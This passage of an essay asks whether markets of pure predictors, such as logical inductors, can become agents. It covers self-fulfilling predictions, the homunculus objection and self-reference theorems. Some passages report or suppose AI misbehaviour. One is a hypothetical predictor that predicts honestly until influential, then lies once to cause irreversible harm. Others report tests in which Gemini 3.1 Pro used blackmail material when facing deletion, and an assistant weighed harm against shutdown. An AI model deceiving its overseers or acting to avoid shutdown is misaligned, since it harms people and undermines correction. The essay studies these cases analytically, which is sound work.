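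If a logical inductor's prices control an actuator, its traders bet on events that the prices help to cause, so it lacks the protection of fixed data. Its main protection is that small traders profit from accuracy but cannot charge for making events more predictable. This makes deliberate steering unlikely, but the prices can still drift towards self-fulfilling predictions.

### Steering without any intention

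Vanessa Kosoy gave an example of such drift in a comment on John_Maxwell's post. A predictor announces either A or B each day. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements have no effect. It learns how often each outcome occurs and announces A and B in those proportions.

Suppose the predictor begins by announcing each outcome half the time. B will then occur slightly more than half the time, because 1% of the announcements of A fail. The predictor learns this frequency and announces B slightly more often, which makes B more common still. If it relearned the frequencies from a large new sample each round, A's share would fall by 1% of its current value per round, from 50% to about 18% after 100 rounds and 0.3% after 500. Kosoy argues that the predictor eventually announces B almost always. It never represents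 itself as a cause or compares the two outcomes, so the dualist argument does not rule out this kind of steering.

Demski described a similar case in which someone asks a predictor what they are going to do and often follows its answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and its next answers are easier to follow. Together they reach a fixed point, a prediction that stays accurate when the person acts on it, without either of them aiming for one. If the predictor learns to anticipate these changes, it may predict the fixed point straight away.

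Kosoy's predictor meets all three tests of agent-like behaviour in a weak sense. It affects the world, tends towards an outcome, and is somewhat sensitive to consequences. If announcements of B began to fail more often than announcements of A, it would drift towards A instead. But it doesn't favour B for any benefit B brings, and it would drift towards a disaster just as readily if predictions of disaster were the most reliable.

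Kosoy also raised the more troubling possibility that a hypothesis inside a predictor might itself be an agent with its own goals. It could predict honestly until it had gained enough influence, then make one false prediction to cause something irreversible. In a market, such a trader would spend its savings on moving a single price. Paying for accuracy would make it lose money, but only after the damage was done. The small-trader result offers no protection because this trader is already rich and doesn't care about its score.

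### Language models as predictors in a loop

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, so they are a natural place to look for this effect. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare them with brains as described by active inference. In this theory, a brain reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it senses both by revising its predictions and by acting to make them true.

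On this view, a language model's outputs are already actions, because people publish them on the web, carry out the plans they contain and use them in other software. But in 2023 the effects rarely fed back into the model, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues say developers could close this feedback loop by training on web text that includes earlier models' outputs, fine-tuning on conversations with users, or updating a model continuously as it is used. They predict that a tighter loop would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions.

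This prediction rests on an analogy with brains, and the results on learning rules suggest that the prediction is too general. Text from the web is fixed by the time a new model learns from it, even if an older model wrote some of it. Training on that text could produce drift like that of Kosoy's predictor, but it wouldn't directly reward a model for choosing outputs with predictable effects. Continuous training that scored outputs by their later results could directly reward such choices.

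*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) argues that prediction explains what current models do better than a stable set of preferences does. Its main evidence comes from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The model often recognised that a test was artificial, and when it took the situation to be an evaluation, it still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. In one case, where the model faced deletion and had access to blackmail material, it identified the set-up as a safety test in its reasoning and wrote, "This perfectly fits the scenario." Unethical behaviour in a recognised test would be surprising from a model that was only trying to look good, but might be expected from one that was continuing the most coherent story.

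It also cites an experiment from *The Artificial Self* in which an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the description of the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing its goal. This fits the idea that a model acts partly on its predictions of what a character like itself would do, but the result could also come from a model with preferences that change when it is given a different identity. Neither experiment let the model's outputs change the data it later learned from, so neither tests the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

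## The objection that agency is only moved into the parts

Economists usually explain a market by assuming traders who have beliefs, want money and choose the trades that earn them the most. Such a trader is already an agent. If the traders inside a reasoner are like this, we have explained one agent by assuming many, and we still have to explain how each trader can pursue a goal. If each trader contains its own market, the same question arises about the traders in that market, and so on without end.

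Philosophers call this the problem of the homunculus, the "little man in the head". Saying that people see because a little man inside them looks at their retinal images doesn't explain sight, because he has to see too. Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, argues that psychology must not explain intelligence by intelligence, whether by crediting a clever Creator or by putting clever homunculi in charge of the nervous system.

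A critic of the market model could argue that the agency is hidden in the traders, in the actuator, or in whoever chose the wiring, the budgets and the goals. Some of these objections may apply to a given market while others do not.

### Whether the traders are already agents

The traders in a logical inductor are programs that an algorithm lists blindly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh similarly describe the components of markets that pay for results as programs that come from a possibly infinite collection and don't maximise anything. In their account, training changes only how much money each program has. According to this reply, the market's intelligence comes from the movement of money between programs.

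For example, suppose two programs bet on rain every day. One always puts the chance at 20% and the other at 80%. Each starts with $100 and stakes all its money each day, dividing it between "rain" and "no rain" in proportion to its forecast. The price of rain is the average of the two forecasts weighted by wealth, which is 50% on the first day. If it rains, the first program's $20 on rain becomes $40 and the second program's $80 becomes $160. The next day's price is therefore 68%, and after a second rainy day it is 76%. A statistician who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would get the same figures from Bayes' rule. The market has learned from the weather, although neither program has learned anything or represents a wish for money.

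This fits Dennett's more general view, described in Godfrey-Smith's *Towers and Trees* (2025), that every adaptive improvement rests on a process that generates variants and tests them. In a logical inductor, the list of programs supplies the variants and the betting tests them.

But the list contains every polynomial-time program, including any that plan and pursue goals. If such programs forecast well, they will grow rich, and the mature market may contain many agents. The reply still holds, because the theory explains how those agents gained influence and doesn't assume that they exist at the start. Natural selection explains clever animals in much the same way.

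The main difficulty is the time needed to search for useful programs, since there are about 10³⁰ different strings of 100 bits and a useful program may be far longer than that. People who build working markets therefore start with capable components, such as the language models used by Qi and colleagues. The objection does apply to those markets if anyone offers them as an account of what agency is. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope for an approach between these two, in which a market divides a long task among many components. Each component can then be simple, and a search through simple programs finds useful ones sooner.

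### Traders with no intelligence

The best-known evidence that a market can do well with thoughtless traders is Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). The work began with a course on program trading. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022), Sunder recalls that the students had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his, so he and Gode wrote a one-line strategy.

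The market had six buyers and six sellers of an unnamed good. Each seller had a private cost for each unit, and each buyer had a private value for each unit. A buyer who pays $70 for a unit worth $100 to them gains $30, and a seller who receives $70 for a unit that costs $50 gains $20. Efficiency is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible. To reach that maximum, the buyers who value the good most must buy from the sellers with the lowest costs.

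In Gode and Sunder's program, a seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn. A second version let traders sell below cost or buy above value. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiency, in per cent, of five markets with different costs and values.

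| Market | Random, no limits | Random, no losses allowed | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Second | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Third | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Fourth | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Fifth | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

Gode and Sunder were so surprised that they spent months looking for errors in their software. They found many, but none that changed the result.

Sunder attributes the market's efficiency to the auction's rules. A buyer with a value of $150 bids higher on average than one with a value of $60, and the auction gives priority to the highest bid, so the buyer with the higher value usually wins. Traders can also try again. If a seller with no costs and a buyer with a value of $1 each name one random price up to $1, they agree only half the time. Sunder puts the lowest expected efficiency with repeated rounds at 81%, even in markets with many traders who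 ought not to trade.

These traders do more than the name "zero intelligence" suggests. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no organiser could impose it, because the organiser would have to find out what the good is worth to each buyer and confiscate any money above that amount. They conclude that the constraint belongs to the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* also finds more rationality in these traders than readers had assumed. Without the ban on losses, efficiency in the fourth market falls from 98.2% to 48.8%, as the table shows. Still, refusing a loss only requires comparing two numbers, and pursuing a goal requires much more than that.

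A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured who ended up with the goods, while a prediction market's product is its prices. Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices do not settle down when traders act at random. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in their simulations with random traders, compared with 1.70 with people and 1.74 with a simple program that learned from past bids. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* cites Cliff and Bruten's finding that random traders' average price comes close to the theoretical price only when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), Gode and Sunder themselves noted that random traders' individual profits were further from their theoretical levels than people's were.

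*Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets* (Othman 2008) simulates a prediction market with random traders. Each trader has a fixed belief about an event's probability and either bids a random price below that belief or asks a random price above it. The resulting prices resemble those of real prediction markets. But the model draws the beliefs from a distribution whose average is defined as the event's true probability. The knowledge therefore comes from outside the market, as the costs and values do in Gode and Sunder's model.

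Both studies show that good rules can produce an orderly result from parts that don't think. They don't test selection by wealth, because successful traders don't gain influence in either study. They also don't show that such a market can act, because neither market had an actuator or chose between options.

### When simpler parts explain a mind

Dennett's solution to the homunculus problem allows homunculi as long as each level of them is less intelligent than the one above. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes his earlier description of a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember and oversee, then divides each of those among less clever ones. The parts at the bottom only need to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. The regress stops because each division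 leaves less intelligence to explain.

Some traders are already too simple to break down into smaller agents. For example, a trader that buys whichever is cheaper, a sentence or its double negation, does little more than compare two numbers.

In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor sets out three conditions that philosophers usually place on such explanations. The parts' abilities must differ from the whole's, they must be simpler, and breaking the parts down further must eventually lead to parts with no intelligence. The explanation fails if any step merely assigns the original ability to a part.

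*Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (Sober, 1982) shows that such an explanation can account for one instance of a process without explaining what the process is. An animal may digest a meal because a parasite in its gut digests it. This can be a good explanation of what happened to that meal, but it doesn't explain what digestion is. Similarly, a market of shrewd, greedy traders could explain why a robot drove to its charger on Tuesday, but not what it is to pursue a goal, because the traders' own pursuit of profit would need the same explanation.

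Figdor thinks that even this concedes too much to the critics. Planets and atomic nuclei both rotate, and nobody considers it a fallacy to mention both in one explanation, because the equations of angular momentum define rotation at any scale. Figdor argues that psychology is starting to acquire such equations, including a mathematical model of how people decide between two options. If researchers had an equally clear standard for agency, it wouldn't matter whether the traders met it too. The tests of agent-like behaviour attempt to provide such a standard, but their results depend on where one draws the system's boundary, so they support the market model much less than the equations support talk of rotating nuclei.

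Dennett has since changed part of his view. He regrets comparing the mind to a committee, which suggests an orderly bureaucracy, and now thinks that brain cells compete in a marketplace. They need energy and raw materials, and they use chemical rewards such as dopamine to gain greater influence in their networks. Dennett says he had stopped the regress at least one step too early, because a neuron is a mindless machine but still has something to lose. A circuit in a computer gets its electricity regardless of how well it performs, and he suspects this is why people feel a computer could never care about anything.

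A trader falls somewhere between the two. It loses influence over prices when it bets badly, as Dennett's neuron loses influence in its network, but it doesn't need money to stay in existence. If agency requires having something at stake, then a logical inductor has less agency than a brain. Dennett presents his view of neurons as a change of mind and doesn't cite an experiment that tests it.

### Whether the actuator makes the decision

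The actuator, the device that reads the market's prices and acts on them, may not be simple even if the traders are. Demski raises this worry in *FixDT* while looking for actuators that a market could easily learn to use. One idea comes from active inference, the theory that brains act to make their predictions true. The actuator would take the market's probabilities for each action, shift them towards actions that lead to success, and choose an action using the shifted probabilities.

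Suppose a robot faces its charger and predicts a 50% chance that its motor will run. The actuator moves each probability a tenth of the way towards 100%, so the motor actually runs 55% of the time. When the robot corrects its belief to 55%, the motor runs 59.5% of the time. After 20 corrections the belief is about 94%, and it stops changing only at 100%. If the robot faces a ledge instead, the actuator must shift the probability towards zero, and the belief will fall until the robot stays put.

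The robot does the right thing both times, but the actuator has to represent chargers as good and ledges as bad, and it needs information about which of them the robot would reach by running the motor. Demski calls this "actuator decision theory". The more the actuator shifts the probabilities, the easier it is for the market to learn good behaviour. One might as well have the market supply all its beliefs to the actuator and let the actuator choose the best action, which is ordinary decision theory.

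In the example, an actuator that moved the belief only a thousandth of the way to 100% would still leave 100% as the only fixed point. The size of the shift affects only how fast the belief changes. What the robot ends up doing depends on the direction of the shift, which comes from the actuator.

This worry doesn't apply to every actuator. The motor in the earlier account of FixDT responds to the robot's belief in the same way whether a charger or a ledge is ahead, so its wiring contains no information about which is better. One can test any design by swapping the charger for the ledge and seeing which part has to behave differently. If the actuator does, it makes at least part of the decision. With the simple motor, the rule that picks the best fixed point has to behave differently, so neither the motor nor the traders make the choice.

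### Whether the designer makes the decision

The remaining possibility is that the agency belongs to whoever set up the market. The predictors' budgets alone can determine what the market chooses, as they do in the five-and-ten problem.

A theorem by John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, shows how much such choices can hide. Garrabrant and colleagues had shown that a market containing every polynomial-time trader can produce prices that none of them can exploit. Wentworth proved the converse, that any prices none of these traders can exploit are the prices of some market containing them all.

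Suppose a single forecasting program, with no traders inside it, posts prices every day. Let T(P) be the shares a trader orders at prices P, with purchases positive and sales negative. Now add a counter-trader M that always takes the other side, so that M(P) = −T(P). If the trader buys ten shares, the counter-trader sells ten. Their orders add up to zero, so a market of these two traders can settle at the program's prices.

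So far, this would work for any prices, even exploitable ones. Budgets rule those out. The counter-trader loses whatever the trader gains, so if the trader could exploit the prices, the counter-trader would eventually run out of money and could no longer match the trader's orders. But if the trader cannot exploit them, its gains have a ceiling. If the ceiling is $40, a counter-trader with a little more than $40 can keep matching the trader's orders forever. The argument extends to all the traders at once, because the counter-trader can take the other side of their combined orders, provided that their total budget is finite.

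Any predictor good enough to resist exploitation has the same prices as some market, even if it contains nothing that looks like a trader. Being a market therefore adds no restriction, and asking whether a market of pure predictors can be an agent amounts to asking whether any good predictor can be one. A predictor with no internal competition could post the same prices, so the case for or against agency can't rest on a feature specific to markets, such as competition between traders.

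The theorem also shows little about where the intelligence is. The counter-trader cancels everyone else's orders at every price, so the market could settle just as well at prices other than the program's. To single out the program's price, the counter-trader could also buy below that price and sell above it. But then it would need to know the price, so it would have to contain the forecasting program or a record of its answers. A record would be no use for testing agency, because the test of changed consequences depends on what the prices would have been if the world had responded differently.

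Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove a similar result about neural networks. They rewrite a standard network as a market in which each component buys the current state, applies one layer of the network to it and passes it on. Only components whose settings match the network's layers receive money. The market then computes exactly what the network does, but whoever gave out the money had to know those settings already.

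So a system's apparent agency can come entirely from its designer, but it doesn't always. Evolution wired human nerves and gave people hunger and fear, but few would say that evolution is the agent when a person looks for food. The test is whether the system adapts after its designer stops intervening. The thermostat with the rewired heater fails this test. A market that pays for results adapts by itself, even though its designer chose the reward, because it shifts money to other components when an action stops earning that reward.

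### The search for an atom of agency

Some of the dissatisfaction with these models comes from having a basic unit of prediction but not of action. In logical induction, the unit of prediction is a trader with a small amount of predictive ability. Many traders combine into one large predictor, and wealth determines how much each contributes. An agent's action implies both a prediction and a desire, and nobody has found an equally small unit that contains both and has a natural rule for gaining and losing influence.

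A thermostat behaves as though it predicted that the radiator would warm the room and wanted the room at a certain temperature, but thermostats don't combine the way traders do. The weather will show whether a trader who puts the chance of rain at 20% deserves more influence than one who puts it at 80%, but no measurement of the room can show whether a thermostat should be set to 18° or 22°.

The hypotheses in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues come closer to being agents, because each pairs an action with a promised reward. But they are still more like parts of a choice than small agents, because they all compete for the same external reward. The auction can therefore correct their promises without having to weigh one desire against another.

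Richard Ngo has a different complaint, that logical inductors have exactly two layers, propositions and the traders that bet on them. Traders cannot bet on other traders. This seems arbitrary to Ngo, because minds appear to build concepts out of simpler concepts, and the success of deep neural networks suggests that such layering is important. But Ngo also sees a difficulty in adding layers, because a trader is only more or less profitable and never turns out true or false as a proposition does, so it is unclear what would settle a bet on one.

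One commenter replied that a few kinds of thing are sometimes enough. Category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, has objects, maps between objects, maps between categories, and maps between those maps, and mathematicians rarely need a further kind. Traders can also bet on logical statements about logical inductors, and so indirectly on one another. Ngo largely agreed and said that complex structure among the traders would not be surprising. But the details may matter, because a trader can adopt a policy of doing the opposite of what the market predicts once the market becomes too confident, which limits how precisely prices can describe the traders.

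Ngo's complaint also affects how well Dennett's defence fits these markets. Dennett's programmer reaches simple parts through many small steps, each of which explains a little. A logical inductor goes from the whole market to its traders in one step. Those traders can be any programs that run in polynomial time, from a one-line rule to something as elaborate as a mind. The market explains a good deal about how the whole system works if the rich traders are simple, but if they are elaborate, most of what needs explaining is inside them.

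## Whether a market can hold stable beliefs about itself

If a robot acts by predicting its own actions, its market has to price claims about its own prices. Suppose the motor runs on a given day exactly when the price of "the motor runs today" is above 50 cents. A bet on the motor is then also a bet on that price. Logicians have long distrusted self-reference like this. "This sentence is false" leads to a contradiction whether we assume it is true or false, and sentences built like it limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

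### A sentence about its own price

Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ is below 50 cents today". If the price is 40 cents, χ is true, so traders can buy something worth $1 for 40 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, so traders should sell. The backwards motor creates the same problem in a physical device, because it runs exactly when the robot assigns a probability below 50% to the motor running.

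Orders in a logical inductor must vary continuously with the price, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. It could instead buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually in between, so that it buys half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this rule to mean that traders can observe prices only to finite precision.

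The market can now balance near 50 cents, but χ still has to be either true or false. Suppose the sentence has a new version each day, with χₙ referring to the price on day n. If the price were exactly 50 cents every day, every version would be false, and a trader that sold one share a day would make 50 cents each time. If the price were always slightly below 50 cents, a buyer would make about the same profit. The price therefore has to be sometimes below 50 cents and sometimes not. The proportion of true versions keeps returning to about half, and no efficient program can find a pattern to exploit. Once day n has passed, anyone with enough computing time can work out what the price was, and the price of χₙ then moves to $0 or $1.

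This also implies that the market must be slower than its traders. If a trader could compute the day's exact price in polynomial time, it could determine whether χₙ was true before betting. It could then buy when χₙ was true and sell when it was false, making about 50 cents a day forever. Continuity would not prevent this, because the trader's order would be a fixed number computed in advance.

### What the theorems guarantee

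Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of sentence φ on day n. The introspection theorem concerns any series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a fast program can write out, together with lower bounds aₙ and upper bounds bₙ. For any margins δₙ that a fast program can compute and that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
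- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

For example, suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n is always 83 cents. The market eventually becomes almost certain that this price is between 80 and 90 cents, and almost certain that it is not between 85 and 90. The theorem doesn't cover the claim that it is between 83 and 90. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents a simpler version of the theorem and calls the property self-knowledge.

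The margins are needed because, as *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows, an exact principle, "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1", can lead to a contradiction. Let λ be the sentence "λ does not have probability 1", and suppose that λ does have probability 1. By the principle, the reasoner is certain that λ has probability 1. The reasoner is also certain that λ is false if it has probability 1, since that follows from what λ means. So the reasoner is certain that λ is false, which contradicts the supposition. Hence λ does not have probability 1. But that is what λ asserts, so we have proved λ, and a reasoner that is certain of everything provable must give it probability 1. This contradiction arises when the principle is one of the reasoner's own axioms. The principle might still be true of some reasoner that doesn't have it as an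 axiom.

The paradox resistance theorem covers χ and similar sentences. Let p be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose the axioms prove, for every n, that χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < p. Then Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p as n grows. Introspection helps to explain why. If p is 80% and the price of χₙ stayed at 60 cents, the market would become almost certain that the price was below 80 cents. χₙ asserts exactly this, so its price would have to be near $1 instead of 60 cents. If the price stayed at 95 cents, the same reasoning would push it towards zero. This doesn't happen when the price is very close to 80 cents, because the market can't tell precisely enough whether the price is above or below 80.

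Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is to be true: "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow." Growing confident that the claim is true makes it likely to be false, and growing confident that it is false makes it likely to be true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it as above or below 80%.

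The same reasoning applies to the ordinary motor, which runs when its price is above 50 cents. A price of 90 cents cannot last, because the market would become almost certain that the price was above 50 cents and therefore that the motor would run. In the long run, each day's price must be close to $0, 50 cents or $1, but introspection does not determine which.

The self-trust theorem is, roughly, that E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p, where P_later is the market's later price, E_now is today's expectation, counting φ as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". Even if φ looks unlikely today, the market's current probability for φ, given that it will price φ above 95 cents next month, is at least 95%. The market therefore treats a future rise in its price for φ as justified.

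The exact version replaces the condition with a weight w, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p, giving E_now(φ × w) ≳ p × E_now(w). The weight is necessary because of sentences like "next month's price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If next month's price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so today's market should not defer to that price. If the market learns only that next month's price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it should give the sentence a probability of about 50%.

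A self-predicting agent needs some self-trust to carry out a plan over several days, because tomorrow's prices will control the robot's motor tomorrow. But the theorem only concerns the accuracy of those prices. A market could assign a probability near 1 both to tomorrow's prices being accurate and to those prices sending the robot over a ledge.

All three theorems describe what happens eventually across a whole series of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how long this takes are poor. The theorems guarantee nothing about one sentence on one day, so a robot that relied on them could be badly wrong about itself for years.

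### Probabilistic logic

An earlier result gives exact statements where logical induction gives approximate ones. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent and sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because such a language could then express "this sentence is false". In 2013, at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in this theorem. A language can contain a symbol P for a reasoner's own probabilities, as long as the reasoner knows them to within any margin above zero but not exactly.

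The reflection principle is that if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b. Suppose G is the sentence "P(G) is below 50%". If P(G) were below 50%, the reasoner would be certain that it was, so P(G) would be 100%. If P(G) were above 50%, the reasoner would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0%. P(G) must therefore be exactly 50%. The reasoner is then certain that P(G) lies within any range that has 50% strictly inside it, such as 49.999% to 50.001%, yet it gives only a 50% chance to P(G) being below 50%. Its uncertainty about its own belief is infinitesimal, which means smaller than every positive fraction but not zero.

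Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani to prove that such a reasoner exists. Brouwer's theorem applies to continuous functions, but the response to G jumps from 100% for any belief below 50% to 0% for any belief above it. Kakutani's theorem allows a belief to have a set of permitted responses. If every probability from 0% to 100% is permitted at a belief of exactly 50%, a vertical line joins the two halves of the graph, and 50% is a permitted response to itself. The theorem requires that each set of responses be non-empty and have no gaps, and that the graph include its own edges. The full proof applies the theorem to all sentences at once.

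1. Take every coherent way of assigning probabilities to the sentences of the language. At this stage the symbol P doesn't have to describe anything correctly.
2. For each assignment, collect all the assignments that describe it correctly. These are certain of every true statement that one of its probabilities lies strictly between two fractions.
3. Check Kakutani's conditions. The collection is never empty, because one can always read the symbol P as referring to the assignment in question. A mixture of two correct descriptions is also correct. The limit of a series of correct descriptions is correct too, because if a probability lies strictly between a and b, so do all the probabilities close enough to it.
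4. By Kakutani's theorem, some assignment belongs to its own collection, which means that it describes itself correctly.

The third step would fail for statements such as "the probability is at least 50%", because the values 49%, 49.9% and 49.99% get ever closer to 50% but none of them is at least 50%. The proof therefore requires the reasoner's infinitesimal doubt.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses Kakutani's theorem in a similar way to construct a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even about programs that consult the device. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. Suppose a program asks this question about itself with p set at 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes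 and 1 if it is no. The device can answer yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. Logical inductors are computable, but their estimates of their own probabilities are only approximate, and the errors take time to shrink.

### When the truths depend on the prices

Theorems of arithmetic join the list of established sentences regardless of their market prices, but once the market controls a motor, whether "the motor ran on Monday" joins the list depends on Monday's price. Garrabrant and colleagues do not say that their results cover this case, but their definitions appear to allow it.

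*Logical Induction* defines a deductive process as any computable sequence of finite lists of sentences in which each list contains the one before. It places no condition on where the sentences come from. The paper's algorithm sets the prices on day n using only the lists up to that day and the earlier prices, so the market and the motor can take turns. The market sets Monday's prices, the motor responds, the result joins Tuesday's list, and the market sets Tuesday's prices. If the motor's response is computable, so is the whole sequence of lists, which then meets the definition. The proof that no efficient trader can exploit the prices seems to apply unchanged.

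Paradox resistance seems to apply as well. It requires the axioms to prove, for each day, that the backwards motor runs if and only if its price is below 50 cents. If the axioms include basic arithmetic and the record of what the motor did, they can prove this even if nobody described the wiring to the market, because arithmetic is enough to work out what the price was. The price should therefore approach 50 cents, and the motor should run about half the time, in a pattern that no efficient program can predict.

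The inference is weaker for real machines, because motors sometimes slip. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that a program can list all the axioms, and no program can list the results of truly random events. They mention that one could give an inductor a random bit each day, but treat this as out of scope. The proof against exploitation would probably still hold, since it limits the trading firm's gains in every possible world. The theorems about self-knowledge are less certain to hold, because they use sentences that describe the program that computes the prices, and that program would now depend on outside events.

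At least one useful theorem covers much less once the market's prices control a motor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices become unbiased on average if a fast program can work out each result before the market has to price the next one. A program would have to recompute the market's price to work out what the motor did, and no trader can do that quickly enough. The result appears on the list, but the theorem as stated requires a program that can calculate it. The theorem would therefore cover only days far enough apart for the calculation to finish.

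### Where choice could remain

Some researchers suspect that people feel they are choosing only because they don't yet know what they will conclude. On this view, someone deciding between tea and coffee is waiting to find out which they will want, and the decision is over once they know. This idea creates a problem for logical inductors, which was raised in 2026. The price of every sentence converges, so an inductor's uncertainty about its own conclusions fades. If choice is only this uncertainty, the inductor loses its agency as it becomes more rational.

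The difficulty is real but limited, because convergence applies to each sentence separately, and "the motor runs on day n" is a different sentence for each day. If next year's action depends on a calculation the inductor has not yet done, such as a distant digit of π, the inductor can be unsure of that action however long it has run. Even an agent that is sure what it will do may still be sensitive to consequences, just as a driver who is certain to stop at a red light would not have stopped if the light had been green.

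Richard Ngo has suggested that probabilistic logic might provide a better account of choice. Two of its features could represent choice: the infinitesimal uncertainty about one's own beliefs, and the many fixed points that the proof allows. The uncertainty seems to offer little, because it affects the action only when the belief is exactly at the threshold. If the ordinary motor's price is near $1, the reasoner is certain that the price is above 50 cents and that the motor will run.

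Different fixed points can give the same sentence different probabilities. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is above 50%", which expresses the ordinary motor in logic. Kakutani's argument still works when restricted to assignments that give H a probability of 100%, because any correct description of such an assignment also gives H 100%. The same is true for 0%. With a separate sentence for each day, there is a fixed point for every possible schedule of running and not running. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* calls sentences like H truth-tellers, and explores a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem as a way to analyse them. In ordinary logic, Löb's theorem settles the corresponding case, since it shows that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. No result that simple can settle H, because H can consistently have a probability of either 0% or 100%.

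Logical inductors have much of the same freedom. One can infer from the results of Garrabrant and colleagues that, for any schedule a fast program can compute, some logical inductor makes the motor follow it exactly. The construction starts with a list that reports the motor as running on the scheduled days and only on those. An inductor given this list learns the pattern, so its price for "the motor runs on day n" approaches $1 on the scheduled days and $0 on the others. After some day, every price is on the correct side of 50 cents, and a motor wired to the prices does what the list reports. One can then correct the finitely many earlier prices by hand without making the market exploitable, so that the list is a true record of what the motor does on every day.

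There is an inductor whose motor always runs, one whose motor never runs, and one whose motor runs every other day. If a fast program can tell which days have a charger ahead and which have a ledge, there is also an inductor that drives to every charger and stops at every ledge, and another that does the reverse. All of these inductors predict themselves equally well.

This freedom has limits. *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that there are only countably many inductors, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are too many possible schedules to number this way, so inductors can follow only some of them. More importantly, an inductor's program already fixes which schedule it follows. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues searches through possible prices in a set order and takes the first that leaves the trading firm with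 almost nothing to gain. If both "run" and "stay" would pass, the algorithm picks whichever comes first, regardless of whether a charger or a ledge is ahead.

In *complete feedback*, Demski advises that a system meant only to predict should be as open as possible with its users about cases where any of several forecasts would come true if made, and should leave important decisions to people. That is sensible for a forecasting tool, but it puts the choice among those forecasts outside the market.

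Showing that a market of pure predictors can choose for itself would require a theorem about how the market selects among its fixed points. The theorem would have to allow for chance in the world and for traders who earn money only by being accurate. It would have to show that the price of each action approaches a fixed point of the true response function, and that replacing the charger with a ledge changes which fixed point that is. It would also have to hold for almost any order in which the algorithm lists its traders and searches its prices, since otherwise whoever picked the order might have made the choice. The theorem would need to assume more than the logical induction criterion, because the inductor that drives over every ledge also satisfies that criterion.

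## Whether a market can learn what it controls

A robot whose motor responds to a market price still has to learn that the price controls the motor. FixDT gains little if a designer has to supply this knowledge, so the market would have to learn from experience which events its prices affect.

"Conditioning" has two meanings here. Bayesian conditioning uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities on evidence. Behavioural conditioning is learning by association that changes what an animal does. It is Pavlovian when one event comes to predict another, as when a dog salivates at a bell that precedes food. It is instrumental when behaviour changes because of its results, as when a rat presses a lever more often because pressing brings food. A market that moves money towards accurate traders can carry out Bayesian conditioning exactly. Once a price controls a motor, the same movement of money also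 produces something like a habit.

### Wealth that follows Bayes' rule

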